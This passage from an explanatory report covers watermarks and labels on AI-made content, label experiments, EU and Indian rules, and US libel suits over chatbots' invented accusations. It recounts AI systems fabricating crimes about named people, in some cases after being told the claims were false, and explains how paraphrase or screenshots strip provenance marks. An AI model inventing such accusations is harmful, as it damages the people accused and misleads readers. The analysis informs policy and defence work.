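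Image generators make it easier to produce a picture that fits a particular rumour. In 2017 somebody had to find the charity's film from Karachi and cut off its ending before it could pass for a real kidnapping, while in 2026 someone could generate a clip of a black ambulance to suit the legend, and make another if the first attracted few viewers. This could increase the number of false accusations, make some of them more believable, and direct them at a recognisable type of vehicle or building. The danger is plausible, but its size can't be judged from either case. Nobody has shown that the attackers in Recea-Cristur saw an AI-made clip, and the claim that AI-made pictures drew people to the mosque in Ujjain comes from the police, who were one side in the clash. Visible marks on AI-made clips would help only with the part of the problem that generators cause.

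Neither case began with an accusation that a language model had invented in text. People told the story of the black ambulance before language models existed, and the dispute in Ujjain arose from a real building plan. Reports of what chatbots wrote about Mark Walters, Martin Bernklau and Wess Roley mention no physical attack caused by those statements.

A few famous cases are not enough to rule out an attack prompted by a language model's fabricated accusation, because they don't replace a systematic search of police and court records. An attacker might have read the accusation in a private chat and never mentioned it, or heard it from a friend who didn't say where it came from. Even if investigators had a saved answer that the attacker had read, they would still have to check that the model wasn't repeating an accusation people had already made.

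## Provenance marks and labels on AI-made content

Mismatched number plates exposed one viral clip of the black ambulance as AI-made, but better generators will make fewer such mistakes. Technology companies have therefore built two systems for recording where a file came from. One attaches a signed record to the file, and the other hides a pattern in the content itself.

### Signed records and hidden watermarks

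The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the main standard for signed records, which users see as Content Credentials. According to a Washington Post article copied in the AI Incident Database, a record can list the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it or the AI system that generated it.

When a program makes a picture, it calculates a fingerprint of the file, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered even one pixel. It puts the fingerprint and the file's history into a note, which it signs with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, then check the fingerprint against the file. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches, the holder of the secret key signed the note and nobody has changed the picture since.

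The signature makes changes to the note detectable, but it doesn't stop people from removing the note. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) points out that a screenshot doesn't include the note, and that platforms which don't support the standard may strip it. A messaging app can also lose it when compressing a photograph into a new, smaller file. A valid note is therefore good evidence of where a file came from, but a missing one shows very little, because many genuine photographs have none.

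SynthID, made by Google DeepMind, is the best-known hidden watermark. It makes slight changes to the content that people don't notice but Google's detector can find. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) reports that it covers images, audio and video made or altered with Google's tools. Because the changes are part of the image itself, they can survive a screenshot. Heavy compression, filters or edits can prevent detection, and the EBU saw the detector miss an AI-made image that had been photographed on a screen.

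| What happens to a picture | Signed record | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Stays | Stays |
| An app compresses it into a new file | Often lost | Survives unless the compression is heavy |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Can survive |
| Someone photographs the screen | Lost | May be lost |

Google's detector finds only Google's watermark, so a negative result is weak evidence that a picture is not AI-made. In a made-up example, a newsroom checks 100 suspicious pictures, 50 of which are AI-made, including 20 made with Google's tools. The detector finds 18 of those 20 and raises no false alarms. Of the 82 remaining pictures, 32 are AI-made, so a negative result lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 50% to 39%.

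A positive result is much more useful. Early in 2026, pictures spread that seemed to show a young Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York, and his mother, the film-maker Mira Nair, with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. BOOM's *Livestream To Mob Violence* describes how its fact-checkers traced the pictures to a parody account on X known for AI-made images. They then used the SynthID detector, which indicated that Google's models had created or edited "most or all of the content". Genuine documents mentioned Nair in connection with a party after a film screening in 2009, which made the pictures easier to believe. The detector confirmed that the pictures were AI-made, as their source already suggested, but it could not show whether Mamdani had ever met Epstein.

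### Why text is harder to mark

A language model normally uses a random number to choose among likely next words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes how the company marks the output of its Claude models with a version of SynthID for text, which replaces the random number with one derived from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

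In a simplified version, the model draws two candidate words, the key gives each a score of 0 or 1 as if by tossing a coin, and the model writes the word with the higher score. When the two candidates differ, the chosen word scores 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for words from any other source. After 16 such choices, a marked text has 12 ones on average, but about 4% of unmarked texts would have at least as many. After 100, the average is 75, which fewer than one in a million unmarked texts would reach. If only one word is right, both draws produce it and the choice adds nothing to the mark. Short and factual passages therefore carry a weak mark or none.

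An accusation can be too short for the European code on marking to cover. The statement that a named man abused children takes fewer than ten words, and the United Nations University notes that the code excludes text of under 200 tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, gives this limit as roughly 150 words.

The mark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it survives when someone retypes a long answer word for word. But Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that heavy editing, paraphrase or translation can remove it. The mark is also lost when someone retells a chatbot's accusation aloud, as people in Rainpada retold the kidnapping rumours.

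The mark can also mislead readers about who made an accusation. If a person writes a rumour in Hindi and asks Claude to translate it into Marathi, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the translation carries Claude's mark. A police warning translated the same way would also carry the mark.

An accurate record of origin doesn't make a claim true either. The boys and the motorbike in the Karachi film were real, and so were the dead children in the photograph from Syria. Accurate records would have confirmed that cameras had captured both. A recorded place and date might have exposed the false captions, if the copies had kept the record and somebody had checked it.

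### What platforms show their users

The marks help ordinary users only if platforms read them and display a label. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded the same AI-made video to eight large platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-made, and it did so in a place where few viewers would look.

Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, ran a larger test that October. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with the tool in its own app. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, admitted that platforms displayed provenance information inconsistently and that some read it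 only for internal use.

When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

Companies use different marks, which is part of the problem. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets standards for news metadata, found that Meta's generator used an older kind of tag instead of a C2PA record. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. This should be fairly easy to fix, since the tag is already in the file.

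Users can also check a file themselves if the company that made the generator offers a detector. In August 2026, after laws in Europe and California had begun to require such tools, Indicator ran 243 tests and found that seven providers seemed to have no public detector. Only one of the available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator. Anthropic lets anyone check a file for its signed record, but has so far opened its text detector only to selected organisations, including police, journalists and fact-checkers.

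Neither of Indicator's two platform tests included WhatsApp. WhatsApp could show labels despite end-to-end encryption, because the app on the recipient's phone could read a mark just as it reads the forwarding count. But the mark would have to survive compression, and the label might be as easy to misread as the "forwarded" label.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that describe how a picture was made with labels that warn of possible harm. Both reduced belief in misleading posts. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports in its research review that a plain AI label had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts, and that labels warning of harm were better suited to discouraging sharing.

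That experiment used only misleading AI-made pictures, so it could not show how labels affect other posts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union. Participants judged true and false claims, some with AI-made images and some with human-made ones. One group saw no labels, a second saw the words "AI-Generated" on the AI-made images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

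Participants rejected false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI-made ones. They seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

The researchers measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones as:

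d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means people do no better than guessing. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. At the participants' average level of caution, the difference amounts to accepting about one fewer true claim and one more false claim in every hundred. The difference was barely statistically significant.

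Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, found a similar side effect among 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw 12 posts, six of them AI-made or AI-altered. In two of the three groups, three of those six carried a label. Labels reduced belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.05 standard deviations.

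Even a small gain in belief in unlabelled fakes matters if most fakes have no label. In the German figures, the drop in belief in one labelled fake offsets the gain in five unlabelled ones, so a platform has to label more than a sixth of its fakes to lower average belief in them. In the March test, LinkedIn and Pinterest were far above that level, and Instagram, at one in seven, was slightly below it. The comparison is rough, because people who rarely see labels may infer less from a missing label, but it suggests that a platform that labels very few fakes may not lower average belief in them.

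Labels on text have had mixed effects. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. Such a label would therefore cast as much doubt on a correction as on a rumour. Readers assumed that AI had done all the work, though they didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

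Labeling a text as AI-generated can make readers doubt it without making it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI model had written the message, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about its author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*), and the label made no significant difference. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that, in a representative sample of British adults, the label made information about a policy seem less accurate but did not significantly change support for the policy.

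In one experiment, an AI label had the reverse of the intended effect, making false posts about science more credible and correct ones less so, according to The Debrief. The experiment had just over 400 participants, the smallest sample among these studies, and the larger studies of images found that labels made false posts less credible. Its result is therefore a reason for caution more than a general finding.

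None of the participants in these experiments were made to fear for their children. A parent who thinks a warning about kidnappers has a 10% chance of being true may still keep the children indoors and tell the neighbours, because these precautions take little effort. A label that lowers the parent's estimate to 8% would probably change nothing. Even officials can overlook a mark, as the sheriff's office in Utah did when it shared a picture of the Kirk suspect with a visible Grok watermark.

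### The video of Meera

In August 2026 a video spread in Pakistan that appeared to show the actress Meera in a heated and allegedly physical exchange with her maid, Yasmeen. Kamran (2026) calls it CCTV footage in *Meera footage resurfaces as maid denies assault*. In an earlier video, Yasmeen had accused Meera of beating her several times and showed what she described as injuries. She then denied the assault in a new statement.

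*AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Accuses Actress Meera of Assault*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, treats the case as settled. It states that Yasmeen revealed the video to be AI-made and refers to a "police confirmation" without explaining what the police had confirmed. It cites no technical examination of the video, and its own text is labelled as AI-generated, like that of the monitor's entry on the Romanian ambulance.

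Yasmeen is well placed to say whether anyone hit her, so her denial is a strong reason not to repeat the accusation as fact. She is less able to say how the video was made, unless she saw it being made. Her denial would also fit real footage with a false description. An AI-made video would not explain why she had earlier made the accusation herself.

Testing for a watermark might help, but it would not necessarily show whether the footage was real. SynthID marks content that Google's tools have altered as well as content they have created, so real footage sharpened with Google's AI could carry it. If the footage had no SynthID watermark, any other company's generator could still have made it. A signed record from the security camera would be much better evidence that the footage was real, if the camera made such records and nobody had re-saved the file.

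The uncertainty can harm people on either side of an accusation. An innocent person may be unable to prove that a video is fake. Someone who is guilty can also claim that a real video is AI-made, and labels that people associate with falsehood could make that excuse more convincing.

### The European rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI must add machine-readable marks to their systems' output and design chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI. Organisations that use such systems must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but false AI-made images, audio or video. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations*, 2026).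 That period has now ended, and a provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. GeekWire reports that about 190 organisations signed it, but only 82, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the section on marking.

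According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty to tell readers that AI wrote a text generally applies only to published text that informs the public about certain topics of public interest. It does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The duty would not cover a chatbot's private answer that accuses a neighbour of a crime. The person who asked would know that the accusation came from a chatbot, but friends they told might not.

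### India's labels and three-hour deadline

India amended its rules for internet companies on 10 February 2026. Large platforms must ask users to declare whether their content is AI-made, check the declarations by technical means and label the content clearly, according to Chambers and Partners, a legal directory. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports that an earlier draft required labels to cover 10% of the picture, while the final version only requires them to be prominent. The content must also carry permanent metadata that helps to trace it, where possible. The labelling rules cover audio, images and video made or changed to seem real, so a chatbot's written accusation needs no label.

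*India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that the rules also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. Faster removal helps against a dangerous rumour, but the deadline starts only when the order is issued. Romania's regulator ordered action against the ambulance clips three days after the attack, and the crowd in Karbi Anglong killed two men within two hours of the accusation. WhatsApp also cannot search encrypted chats for the content an order describes.

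The fiercest dispute is over copies of removed material. Rule 4(4) used to ask large platforms to try to use automated tools. It now requires them to use these tools to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under an official order. Platforms that don't comply risk losing their legal protection from liability for users' posts. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta says the rise comes from automated detection of identical copies, not from more orders.

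The Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, argues that the software catches much more. On 25 November its social media head, Manu Jain, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the rule. In his petition, he lists birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that Meta had blocked, and says they all contained the name or picture of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. LiveLaw, a legal news site, has brought its own challenge after Instagram removed its videos about Supreme Court proceedings. Meta opposed Jain's petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January.

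The wedding invitations may have been blocked because of faulty matching, so they don't prove that the government ordered the removal of political posts. The effect on people whose posts were blocked is the same either way. Sinha objects more broadly that many agencies, including state police, can now send removal notices by a separate route, outside the safeguards of an older blocking law. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 2015 partly because it required written reasons and gave the speaker a chance to be heard. Singh notes that the new rules do require notices to give reasons, but three hours leave little time to challenge one. Rahul P., a legal researcher in Bengaluru, warns that platforms will protect themselves by removing too much and become a "speech police".

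Exact matching also works poorly against rumours. Trimming a clip or adding a caption creates a different file that no longer matches. A fact-checker who reposts the original to explain that it is false may also trigger the block. Officials could reduce the harm from wrongful blocks by requiring a person to review each match soon after the software blocks it.

### Whether marks reduce violence

No published study appears to link provenance marks or AI labels to less violence. The experiments measured what people believed or said they would do, and the platform tests measured whether labels appeared.

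The existing figures suggest that any effect through belief would be small. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels cut the share of people who believed false claims with AI-made images from 17.9% to 15.1%, or by about 16%. Suppose that a fifth of the clips behind a rumour are AI-made and that platforms label half of those. Average belief across all the clips would then fall by:

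0.2 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 1.6%

If attacks fell in proportion to belief, they would also fall by 1.6%. A label could do more against a rumour that depended entirely on one AI-made picture. The estimate also leaves out the added belief in unlabelled clips. A warning that ambulances are not stealing children could go on every clip that makes the claim, including those made without AI, but somebody would first have to check the claim.

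Marks may be more useful to investigators. Police in Ujjain or Recea-Cristur could test the clips on suspects' phones and establish that AI had made some of them, which would be better evidence than a caption in a news report. But Anthropic's marks don't identify the user, so police could not use them to find the person who asked for the content. This protects people who use AI lawfully, but it also means these marks alone will do little to deter someone who wants to invent an accusation.

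## Defamation suits in North America

When a language model invents an accusation, the person who typed the question has usually done nothing wrong, so the obvious party for the victim to sue is the company behind the model. Law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine such suits in US courts by June 2026, according to his blog post *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). No US court appears to have awarded damages in any of them.

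### What a plaintiff has to prove

The rules vary by state, but a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, communicated it to someone else, was at fault and caused harm. Lawyers call the second requirement publication, and one reader is enough to meet it.

These rules would not help most victims of the rumours that led to mob killings. The warning that circulated in Acatlán named nobody, so it was not about Ricardo or Alberto Flores until a crowd applied it to them. American law also generally does not allow claims for defaming the dead.

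The level of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Despite its name, actual malice does not require spite. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The Delaware judge Adams (2026) explains in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that if the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must prove this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication.

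This last rule fits language models badly because nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, whereas a newspaper editor reads a story before it appears and may know that it is false. A public figure's best chance is therefore to tell the company about a false claim and show that the model kept making it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggests, in discussing the Starbuck case, that continuing to publish after such a notice might show actual malice by the company, though not by the AI.

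### Whose words are they?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason someone defamed by an X user can sue the user but usually not X. AI companies could claim the same protection only if a model's answer counts as someone else's information.

In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and fellow law professor Jane Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Their view is easiest to accept when a model invents the accusation. For example, no website had accused Mark Walters of embezzlement, so that information could only have come from OpenAI's system.

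A company has a better argument when its model quotes a defamatory blog post word for word, because the blogger wrote the words. Summaries fall somewhere in between. A model may combine a real lawsuit from one page with a company's name from another to produce a false statement that appears on neither. ASIS International reports that a court in Munich has considered who is responsible for such a summary, in a case two publishers brought against Google.

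The main American rulings so far do not settle the matter. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's suit, and it accepted for the purposes of that request that AI output can be defamatory. It could still argue otherwise later.

Section 230 also generally protects a platform when a user posts a screenshot of a chatbot's false accusation, though the user may be liable for repeating it. A victim could therefore win against the chatbot's developer while copies of the accusation stayed online. The distinction between developer and platform is harder to apply to Grok, whose replies appear publicly on a platform with the same owner.

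### Walters v. OpenAI

Fred Riehl, the journalist who asked ChatGPT about the lawsuit, was a board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group for which Walters was a media spokesman. Riehl first asked ChatGPT to open a link to the complaint and summarise it, but ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, according to ABA Journal. After further questions, it still produced a summary, which falsely accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl never published the summary.

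Walters sued in June 2023. OpenAI argued that Riehl had misused ChatGPT and that there was "no listener who believed the alleged defamatory content", as quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules*. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, and both sides then gathered evidence. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

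The judge first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts". OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that answers could be wrong, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. The lawsuit was also newer than the information his version of ChatGPT relied on, and Riehl did not believe the accusation.

The judge also found no negligence. Walters had argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would hallucinate. She replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, but he offered no evidence of that.

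Walters also had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had described him as a nationally known public figure, and the judge agreed that he was a public figure, at least on this subject. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations led the industry, and Walters offered no testimony in response.

Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. The law sometimes presumes that a false statement caused harm, but this statement involved a matter of public concern, so that presumption would also have required proof of actual malice.

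Goldman considers the suit so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance for other cases.

### A reader who believes the answer

If Riehl had believed the charge and acted on it, OpenAI would have lost some of its defences but not all of them.

| Ground | Why OpenAI won | If the reader believes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of fact | Riehl saw the warnings and doubted the charge | Much weaker, unless a warning alone is enough |
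| Negligence | Walters proposed no standard of care | Unchanged |
| Actual malice | Nobody at OpenAI had reason to know of the error | Unchanged, unless someone had told the company |
| Damages | Walters admitted he had none | Weaker if the reader's action cost the victim something |

The first ground depends largely on how much weight a court gives to disclaimers. Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in bringing such suits. Cason did not go quite that far, because she also relied on what Riehl knew from experience about ChatGPT's mistakes. A constituent who asked ChatGPT about Brian Hood might have had no such experience.

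A statement can also be defamatory even if readers realise that it may well be wrong, according to a headline in *Large Libel Models*, Reason's collection of Volokh's posts on these cases. For example, a parent might be choosing between two equally good babysitters when a chatbot generates a claim that one has a conviction for hurting a child. Even if the parent heeds a warning about errors and thinks such claims are wrong half the time, it is sensible to choose the other babysitter, and the accused one loses the job.

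Warnings may also become less effective as models improve. One of the posts quotes an argument that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. Someone who has received 99 correct answers is likely to believe the hundredth, even if a warning appears below it.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that the Walters ruling gives AI companies a reason to be open about their products' failings (AEI). That openness is useful, but the ruling also rewards a company for adding a warning when it could have fixed the problem. Google has since taken the argument further, telling a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not believe its AI Overviews conveyed facts, because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). This is a strange argument for a product meant to answer people's questions.

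Other states need not follow Georgia's approach. Adams writes that a Delaware plaintiff has to prove that the reader would understand the statement as damaging, but not that the reader believed it. Under that rule, Riehl's scepticism alone would not have been enough for OpenAI to win.

Plaintiffs still have trouble proving negligence even when a reader believes the false accusation. Goldman observes that OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard itself and so will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. A plaintiff would do better to identify a specific, affordable precaution that the company failed to take. One plaintiff, a private company in Minnesota, may be able to do this.

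### Wolf River Electric and the customers who cancelled

Wolf River Electric installs solar panels and has about 200 employees, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. In early September 2024, its staff found an AI Overview containing the claim that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed, according to the complaint in Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025).

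The AI Overview cited four pages. Two of them, a 2022 announcement by the attorney general and a local news story about it, covered a real lawsuit against other solar companies and never mentioned Wolf River. The other two, a newspaper article about hidden fees and a customer's review, did not say that the attorney general was suing Wolf River. A reader who followed the links would have found a real case about very similar practices, and would have had to read the list of defendants to notice the mistake.

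The details changed with the wording of the search. One answer dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third wrongly described Wolf River as a lender and mentioned court settlements that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. These inconsistencies are obvious when the answers are compared, but a customer would normally see only one of them.

Software could have caught part of the error by searching each cited page for the company's name, which takes a fraction of a second. The name was missing from two of the four pages. Walters failed to identify this kind of precaution. The search would not have caught everything, since a page may mention a company without accusing it of anything.

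Google's search box also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". Google says its suggestions reflect real searches. People who had heard of the supposed lawsuit may have searched for it, leading Google to suggest the phrase to others, who then saw the false answer. The complaint does not show how the suggestions began.

The warning was also less visible than the ones Riehl saw. According to the complaint, readers had to click "Show more" to learn that generative AI was "experimental" and that they should consult a professional for legal advice. Some of the answers told dissatisfied customers how to complain to the attorney general, and Wolf River says several did.

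PPC Land reports that sales staff noticed cancellations late in 2024. The complaint describes the following losses from nine days in March 2025.

| Date | What the customer allegedly did | Contract price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Cancelled, referring to lawsuits that came up on Google | $39,680 |
| 4 March | Turned down a proposal after reading of the attorney general's suit online | $26,400 |
| 5 March | Cancelled, although Wolf River's chief executive said the claim was false | $150,000 |
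| 11 March | A non-profit organisation cancelled two projects, citing "several lawsuits" | $174,044 |

These add up to about $390,000. Wolf River estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. If customers had cancelled at the March rate all year, the contracts would have been worth about $16 million, so the 2024 figure is not absurd. But a contract's price includes panels and labour the company no longer has to pay for, so the lost profit would be much smaller. Wolf River may also have been looking more carefully for cancellations just before it sued.

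Some customers may have had other reasons to leave. The pages that Google cited included complaints by real customers, and people can blame a lawsuit for a decision they were already considering. The best evidence is a screenshot that one worried customer sent to a sales representative, showing the false answer. If the other accounts are accurate too, this is the best-documented case of people believing a language model's false accusation and acting on it.

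The accusation also seems to have spread beyond Google. On 27 February 2025 a Reddit user wrote that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and a few days later someone who had just interviewed for a job there replied that this was a major red flag. Wolf River says competitors repeated the claim to customers. A customer who heard it from a competitor would not have seen Google's warning or any sign that AI had written it.

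The step from cancelling a contract to attacking someone is still a large one. Cancelling is legal and carries little risk, and a customer can do it alone on a vague suspicion.

Wolf River's legal position is better than Walters's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses, so it may need to prove only negligence. But the two sides have spent much of their time arguing over which court should hear the case. Wolf River delivered its complaint on 14 March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court in June. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. No later ruling seems to be public.

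### A cancelled concert and other mistaken identities

The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert after Google's AI falsely called him a sex offender. He sued and later ended the suit, so no court ruled on whether the company was responsible.

His case could more easily have led to violence than Wolf River's. People can become very angry at someone they believe is a sex offender, and anyone who sees a concert announcement knows where and when to find him. The people who cancelled the event apparently believed the accusation, but someone else who believed it could have gone there to attack him.

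*Battle v. Microsoft* also concerns confusion between people. Volokh describes an AI answer that merged two unrelated documents about people with similar names. The dispute went to arbitration, a private alternative to court that many companies require in their terms of service. An arbitrator's decision need not be public, so even a victory may do little to guide other victims. People who use a company's products may also have agreed to arbitration years before its AI generates a false accusation against them.

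Jimmy Keene, on whom the television series *Black Bird* is based, has also sued Google. He alleges that its AI described him as a convicted murderer serving a life sentence, according to Reason.

In the eighth and ninth suits on Volokh's list, Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over a smaller alleged error. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale but did not decide whether he had committed fraud, and he later settled without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. Google's AI and Grok allegedly generated statements that a court had found him responsible for fraud. Grybniak says the statements continued after he told both companies about them.

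Volokh notes that newspapers often face this kind of claim. It could become the more common complaint about AI if models invent less but still confuse allegations with verdicts. A reader who checked the answer about Grybniak would find a real SEC case, court ruling and $100,000 penalty, and would notice the error only if they understood how the SEC's complaint differed from the court's findings.

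### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker from Tennessee, had already sued Meta over false statements by its AI, including a claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Haynes Boone reports that the case settled after four months.

His dispute with Google is older. According to his complaint, he learned in December 2023 that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was falsely linking him to a notorious white supremacist. It would also argue for his execution when asked. He posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 he complained publicly again. Two days later the employee wrote that she had been unable to help him and had resigned. That month, Google combined Bard with its newer system, Gemini.

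Starbuck wrote to Google again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. He sued on 22 October over 22 statements from the weeks between the letters and the lawsuit. Some said that women had accused him of sexual assault, that someone had accused him of raping a minor, or that he had stalked an ex-wife who does not exist. The last, from 17 October, said that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not argue that any of the statements are true.

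Google argues that Starbuck induced the hallucinations by misusing tools meant for developers. The dates make this somewhat plausible, because 17 of the 22 statements come from the two weeks from 14 to 27 August, as would be natural if somebody was testing the models with one question after another. An answer that only Starbuck saw would not count as published, but that would not make it true or excuse the models' behaviour.

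Starbuck says that others did see such statements. In 2025 a woman asked him whether people had accused him of assault, as a Google AI tool had told her. A similar answer led another person to believe that Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot. The complaint does not name either person, and Starbuck's lawyer admitted in court that identifying them might be difficult.

On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the suit. At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and decide only whether he could possibly win, so her ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone. She put off deciding the new questions that AI raises (Claims Journal, 2026).

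Google relied on Walters's defeat, but Adams saw little similarity between the cases. Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, including what Riehl knew and which warnings he saw. Adams had no record of the warnings Google had shown to people who asked about Starbuck. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false, whereas Starbuck says he repeatedly told Google that its answers about him were false.

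These notices are probably the most important part of his case, but also an uncertain one. Both letters came before all 22 statements, but the judge had neither letter before her and did not know what they said. She reasoned that they might have listed the same false claims, and that the people responsible might have read them and done nothing. If the evidence supports this, Starbuck will have shown something close to actual malice in the traditional sense.

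The evidence could also be less helpful to Starbuck. If the letters complained about an invented assault and the model then invented a shooting, Google would not have known about the shooting claim in advance. It would have known only that its model tended to make false statements about Starbuck. A court would have to decide whether ignoring that tendency was reckless. One could reasonably argue that it was, because a company can restrict what its chatbot says about one person without knowing exactly what it will invent next. OpenAI had done so, crudely, with Hood and Turley.

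Google also argued that Starbuck had not shown enough harm under the law of Tennessee, where he lives. Adams found that Starbuck's emotional distress was enough. Starbuck says he fears that someone will attack him or his family in revenge for crimes he did not commit, and that Charlie Kirk's killing made this fear worse. He also says that the police recently arrested someone for threatening to kill him and that the FBI is investigating several other death threats.

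The ruling does not show that anyone who threatened him had read an answer from Google's AI, and a well-known political activist may receive threats for many reasons. But if other courts agree with Adams, a victim could claim compensation for living in fear of an attack even if no attack has happened.

### A chatbot's word against its maker

Starbuck also relies on statements that Google's AI generated about itself in replies to him. According to these replies, it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked, and it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

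Google replied that Starbuck could not accuse the AI of constantly making things up and then ask the court to believe this. It also suggested that leading questions had produced the answers. Adams declined to accept either point before the two sides had exchanged evidence. She would not rule out that the AI could understand its own design, although she called the theory "sensational".

The judge's decision is defensible as a matter of procedure, but the statements are very weak evidence. When a user accuses a language model of political bias, a confession is a likely continuation of the conversation, whether or not the accusation is true. The value of such a confession depends on how much more often the chatbot would make it if it were true:

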